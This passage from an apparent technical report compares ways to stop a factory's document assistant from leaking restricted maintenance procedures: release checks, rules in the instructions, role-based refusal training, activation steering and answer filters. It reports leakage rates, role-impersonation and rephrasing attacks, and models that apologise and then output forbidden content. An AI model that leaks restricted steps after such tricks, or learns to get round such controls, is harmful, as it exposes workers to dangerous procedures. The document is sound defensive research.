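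Once the check is fairly good, the choice of writer matters more than improving the labels further. At a miss rate of 10%, about two-thirds of Qwen's remaining reproduction comes from cases where the check worked but the model supplied the answer anyway. This is probably also one reason the general document filter in the SafeSearch experiments achieved so little.

The estimates could be much too low because they assume, among other things, only one prohibited passage per question. If the procedure also appears in a shift log and a training handout, and the search returns all three, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The estimates then rise to 14.3% for Llama and 35.1% for Qwen.

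The formula also assumes that the passages left after filtering resemble the benchmark's on-topic articles. Neighbouring pages of the same manual could reveal more than those articles do. But the models probably contain less information about one manufacturer's interlock than about subjects in Wikipedia, which would lower the on-topic rate, and an approved summary might lower it further by giving the writer other material to use. Finally, the formula assumes that misses are random. Both the labelling program and the writer's safety training may tend to miss passages that do not look like procedures, in which case the true rate would be higher.

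The benchmark's accuracy measure also covers more than whether someone could carry out the procedure. The rates come from a single run on small models, so a factory should replace them with rates from its own writer and manuals before relying on the result.

### Delay and wrongly blocked answers

Looking up 20 labels and rights should take far less time than composing the answer. Redaction by a model takes longer. *SD-RAG* needs at least two model calls per answer, while the method that gives the writer everything needs one. Replacing sensitive phrases took longer on average than rephrasing the whole text. The researchers had not expected this, but they did not consider the extra time dramatic, even on modest hardware. The factory could avoid most of this delay by preparing redacted versions in advance, since only a few of its passages need them.

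Excluding unlabelled passages can affect many answers. If a random 5% of passages have no label and each answer normally uses five passages, about 23% of answers (1 − 0.95⁵) lose at least one. In practice, missing labels would cluster in new documents, so a technician asking about a machine that arrived last week might get nothing. The system should therefore alert whoever is responsible for labels when it excludes a passage for lack of one.

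Cruder filters can do much more damage. Liu and colleagues report that filtering passages by how close their embeddings are to the question's reduced copying but lowered a measure of answer quality from 0.39 to 0.13. In another study, removing names and other identifying details reduced the share of relevant passages found by up to 35%. *SD-RAG*'s loss of completeness was smaller, from 0.69 to about 0.60, although the three studies used different measures and material.

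Published results probably make protection look easier than it is. Of the 118 studies in Liu and colleagues' survey, 108 reported that their method improved protection, and in nearly all cases the people who designed the method also tested it. The factory can get a more relevant figure by running a month of real questions through the retriever and the release check, without calling the writer. A maintenance supervisor can then review a sample of the withheld passages and count how many the person asking should have received.

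## Restrictions applied after the writer has the text

When the auditor asks whether the interlock procedure follows the factory's rules, the writer has to read the steps to answer. The release check must therefore let them through. The check also can't stop the writer from supplying steps it learned in training. In both cases, a restriction has to act on the writer or its answer. A designer can put the rule in the writer's instructions, train the writer to refuse certain roles, alter its internal activations as it writes, or filter the finished answer.

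### Instructions to the writer

The easiest control to add is a rule in the writer's instructions, for example that operators must not receive maintenance steps. The writer receives the rule, the person's role, the passages and the question as one text. The rule makes the desired answer more likely but doesn't change the model or the passages.

Srivastav, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Candour*, measured how often such rules fail. They gave three models (8 to 14 billion parameters) the user's role, the disclosure policy and complete records that mixed public and restricted facts. One set of records simulated a company with four roles, from intern to executive, and the other adapted clinical notes for three hospital roles. Depending on the model and the records, 43% to 58% of answers disclosed at least one fact above the user's level, including paraphrased or rounded facts.

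An instruction can also limit the form of an answer. In *MedPriv-Bench* (2026), a test of privacy in medical answers, a 100-word limit cut GPT-5-nano's leakage rate from 54.6% to 14.8%, although the model had the full context. The answers scored 4.53 for usefulness, between the scores with one retrieved passage (4.30) and three (4.88). A short answer has less room for incidental details about a patient. The limit would probably help less in the factory, where the prohibited steps could be the whole answer and might fit in two sentences.

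### Training a writer to refuse by role

A company can train the model on examples that pair a role and a question with either an answer or a refusal. This training adjusts the model's parameters using examples of how to apply the access rules, though the model still receives the role and the rules as text.

In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) compared training with two other designs on questions about databases. They gave each database in two existing test sets, Spider and BIRD, four roles with different access to its tables and columns. The model had to write a database query or refuse. A program could work out the correct decision from the tables and columns involved, so the comparison did not depend on anyone's judgement.

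In the one-step design, a model decided whether to refuse and wrote the query in the same step. In the two-step design, it wrote the query first, and GPT-4o-mini then checked the query against the access rules. The trained models had learned from Spider examples, about half of which were refusals. The percentages below are calculated from the precision and recall the researchers report for refusals when the prompts contained no worked examples.

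| Design | Spider, forbidden requests allowed | Spider, refusals that were wrong | BIRD, forbidden requests allowed | BIRD, refusals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, one step | 29.2% | 8.8% | 23.8% | 35.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, two steps | 13.8% | 10.7% | 5.3% | 22.5% |
| Mistral-7B, one step | 43.9% | 35.8% | 38.7% | 49.8% |
| Mistral-7B, two steps | 15.8% | 9.1% | 13.1% | 23.1% |
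| Mistral-7B, trained on Spider | 7.1% | 6.4% | 19.3% | 43.8% |

Training worked best on Spider but transferred poorly to BIRD, which has more complex databases and longer access rules. A factory could have the same problem when it buys a new machine or introduces a new kind of permit. The two-step design let through fewer forbidden requests on both sets, but its balance between blocking forbidden requests and allowing permitted ones depended on the checking model. When Mistral-7B checked GPT-4o-mini's Spider queries instead of GPT-4o-mini itself, only 5.0% of forbidden requests got through, but 48.2% of the refusals were wrong.

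Long rules caused more errors. Klisura and colleagues report that on BIRD, leakage rose from 5.5% with short rules to 33.0% with long ones in the two-step design, from 12.8% to 19.2% with one-step prompting, and from 8.0% to 40.0% in the trained model. These figures are doubtful because the same results show the two-step design refusing 97.4% of forbidden requests under long rules, which would leave only 2.6% to leak. For both untrained designs, the numbers fit if the reported leakage is actually the share of all queries that the system wrongly refused. The decline in overall reliability is clearer, since the two-step design's F1 score fell from 0.90 to 0.69.

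Smaller models sometimes began with a refusal and then wrote the forbidden query. An operator could likewise get an apology followed by the steps of a prohibited procedure.

The auditor needs an answer that leaves out the steps, so a refusal would not help. Srivastav and colleagues trained a gate to allow or refuse each question before the model answered it, and 50% to 63% of answers still leaked. Once the gate allowed a question, nothing limited the detail of the answer. Training on example answers did no better, with 51% to 65% of answers leaking.

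They had more success with reinforcement learning, which SafeSearch also used. They rewarded detail suited to the person's level and penalised restricted facts, even when the model reworded or approximated them. Leakage fell to between 6% and 17% on the company records and between 10% and 38% on the clinical ones. On the company records, at least 93% of answers remained consistent with the source. This is the closest published match to the auditor's case, but the model learns one fixed policy, so a change in the factory's rules could require more training. The roles were also ranked so that each person could see everything the person below could see, whereas permits for different machines have no such ranking.

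### Changing the model's internal activations

As a language model processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. Two teams with shared members, both led from the University of Science and Technology of China, found that the same question produces distinguishable activations when the stated permission changes. Their methods use those differences to steer the answer.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, average the activations from sample questions to create an "anchor" for each permission. When somebody asks a question, the system measures how far the current activations are from that person's anchor. It answers normally if the distance is small and refuses if it is very large. In between, it adds a correction at selected layers:

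v = α(c_p − h) − β Σ(c_j − h)

Here h is the current activation, c_p the anchor for the person's permission, and each c_j the anchor for a permission the person lacks. The α term pulls the activation towards the permitted anchor and the β term pushes it away from the others. The model needs no further training.

The test used 11,000 synthetic questions covering five company departments, and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The violation rate, based on restricted terms in the answers, was 1.8% to 3.3% when the rules were in the instructions and 0.5% to 0.9% with the new method. Attempts to impersonate another role succeeded 28% to 31% of the time with instructions and 8% to 10% with the new method. The score for answering permitted requests barely changed for Llama and Qwen, but fell from 0.81 to 0.75 for Gemma.

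There was little leakage to remove, since the models had violation rates of only 2.5% to 4.7% without any permission rules. Setting α to zero left the violation rate at 1.3%, and setting β to zero left it at 2.0%. Both rates were the same as with the chosen values, which raises a question about how much the correction itself contributes. Zhang and colleagues expect difficulty with overlapping permissions and with answers that combine information from several departments, and they did not address long conversations.

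Permit, the method of Sun and colleagues, learns its correction from examples. In Qwen2.5-7B, 13 of 3,584 possible directions accounted for 80% of the variation between permissions, so Permit changes the activations only within a small set of directions:

h′ = h + αRᵀ(W_k z + b_k − z), where z = Rh

R reduces the activation h to 32 numbers, called z. W_k and b_k define the learned adjustment for permission k, Rᵀ converts that adjustment back to the size of h, and α sets its strength. The rest of the model stays fixed. An α of about 0.5 worked best, and much larger values also suppressed information that the person was allowed to have.

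Sun and colleagues tested Permit on a set of about 16,000 hospital documents covering four jobs, each with four permission levels. Unlike the department test, this one gave the model the relevant passages, including the restricted facts. The F1 scores cover only the permitted information.

| Control | Llama-3.1-8B, leakage | Llama-3.1-8B, F1 | Qwen2.5-7B, leakage | Qwen2.5-7B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
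| No permission rules | 96.8% | 0.853 | 97.0% | 0.773 |
| Rules in the instructions | 9.0% | 0.832 | 42.2% | 0.538 |
| ControlNet, an earlier activation method | 1.0% | 0.616 | 17.7% | 0.617 |
| Permit | 0.0% | 0.828 | 2.5% | 0.804 |

Permit greatly reduced leakage with little or no loss of usefulness. When users pretended to be administrators, Llama's leakage was 1.0% with Permit and 14.0% with instructions. But Sun and colleagues counted a leak only when the answer contained text that matched a restricted field. This works for a patient's telephone number but would miss a reworded interlock step. They offer no formal guarantee and describe Permit as an addition to existing access control.

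Both methods require access to the model's activations, which a company usually lacks when it rents a commercial model. They may also work better in some languages than in others. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) describes a related method in which a classifier detects harmful requests and triggers a change in the activations. For Qwen in Amharic, the classifier detected 83.6% of harmful requests, but the model failed to refuse 52.1% of harmful requests. At least 35.7% of harmful requests were therefore detected but not refused.

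### Filtering the finished answer

An answer filter checks the writer's answer and passes, edits or blocks it. The filter has to run before the person sees the answer, so an assistant that displays words as it writes them must hold them back until the filter has checked them. The filter also needs access to the person's permissions, or it will block steps that a technician is entitled to see.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a filter that labels the answer independently of the request. A request for arson techniques can get a safe answer, such as an explanation of fire investigation, while an innocent question can get a harmful one. Separate labelling suits the operator's case, because the complaint about the line is innocent but the answer may be harmful. But if the operator guesses a setting and the writer answers "yes", the answer can't be interpreted without the question.

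The filters in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) check each question and answer together. The best of the four systems compared first applies a simple classifier to the model's activations, then combines it with a separate classifier in a second stage. This system was the hardest to defeat and used the least compute, and the researchers considered its refusal rate on real traffic acceptable. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability only if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in sufficient detail. That measure helps find attacks that work on many questions, but a single answer would have been enough for the factory to fail.

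A filter can also compare the answer with the protected text. The eight-token filter that Liu and colleagues tested stopped word-for-word copying, but questioners could still recover facts, and a persistent one could identify the exact source document 42.5% of the time. A language model can be used to filter by meaning instead of matching words, but Srivastav and colleagues report that filtering finished answers did not work as well as their reinforcement learning.

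Wrongly blocked answers are the main drawback, as they were in the AgentReveal tests. If one answer in 1,000 contains a prohibited procedure and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of the others, it would block about ten harmless answers for every prohibited one. The factory could make this more tolerable by referring people to the maintenance desk instead of just refusing.

### From database fields to maintenance steps

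The database results probably make permission decisions look easier than they would be for manuals. A query names its tables and columns, so a checker can compare them with a list, but when a sentence mentions the guard, the checker has to decide whether it explains the interlock or tells someone how to suspend it. Klisura and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to summaries and reports, where violations are subtler.

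The hospital records are closer because the model has restricted text in its context, but leaving out an identity number is simpler than describing a procedure without making it usable. The auditor's report might need to mention that a second person must sign off after a certain step, and several such findings could reveal the sequence. The company records used by Srivastav and colleagues include information of this kind, such as strategic plans, but their test counts separate facts and does not measure whether somebody could carry out a task.

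Most of the models tested have between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and current models may follow access rules more reliably. But Srivastav and colleagues found that stronger models given the same instructions did not match the models they had trained. The ranking of the controls is therefore more useful to a factory than the exact percentages, which it should measure with its own writer and procedures.

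### The case for acting late

The release check applies only to the passages, while a later control can act on anything the writer produces. Srivastav and colleagues argue that models combine sources and draw conclusions that appear in none of them, so no permission attached to a source covers the result. Such permissions also don't cover a procedure that the writer supplies from its own knowledge. A later control can also catch a paraphrase of an unlabelled passage.

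They add that labelling every document precisely is impractical in organisations with millions of files. This argument is weaker for a factory that needs to protect only a few hundred passages, but it applies to shift logs and other documents that staff write every day.

All these controls share the drawback of being probabilistic. If each answer has an independent 2.5% chance of leaking, as Permit's result for Qwen might suggest, the chance of at least one leak in 40 answers is 1 − 0.975⁴⁰, or about 64%. Someone who rephrases a question after each refusal gets more chances to cause a leak. A release check can also fail, usually because of a wrong label, but when it removes a passage, rephrasing the question cannot recover those words.

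With the later controls, the text also stays in the writer's context and could reappear in a later answer, a tool call or a saved note. The models that Srivastav and colleagues trained write their reasoning separately from the answer, so a system that displays or stores that reasoning has to protect it too.

DINUM, the French state's digital directorate, issued *Doctrine IA n°2* (2026) on 3 December. One of its mandatory rules is that security must never rest exclusively on the instructions given to an AI. The doctrine covers AI used for software development within the French state, and its security rules are for the agents that do this work. It does not apply to a factory's document assistant, but the reasoning does, because an instruction depends on the same model it is meant to restrict. The word "exclusively" still allows instructions as one layer among several.

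### Which failures each layer covers

| Failure | Release check | Instructions, training or activation changes | Answer filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search returns a labelled procedure for the operator | Removes it | Make reproduction less likely if the check fails | Can catch steps that reach the answer |
| The procedure has no label or the wrong one | Excludes it if unlabelled, passes it if wrongly cleared | May withhold the steps | May recognise the steps |
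| The writer supplies steps from its training | No effect | May prevent it | May recognise the steps |
| Harmless passages combine into a procedure | Catches only combinations of labelled parts | May prevent it | May recognise the result |
| The auditor needs findings without the steps | Has to pass the steps | Main control | Second control |
| The operator spreads a procedure over several questions | Works if it keeps a history | Unreliable | Needs a history |
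| The system has the wrong identity or permit | No protection | No protection | No protection |

The release check and the answer filter complement each other best because they examine different texts. In the earlier estimate for Qwen-2.5-7B, a check that missed one prohibited passage in ten left a reproduction rate of 23.9%. Adding a filter that caught 90% of the remaining cases would reduce it to 2.4%, while the same filter without the check would leave 8.3%. The 2.4% figure assumes that the two fail independently. If the factory uses one classifier both to label passages and to filter answers, it may well miss the same procedure both times, so the filter should use a different model or compare answers with a human-checked list of protected steps.
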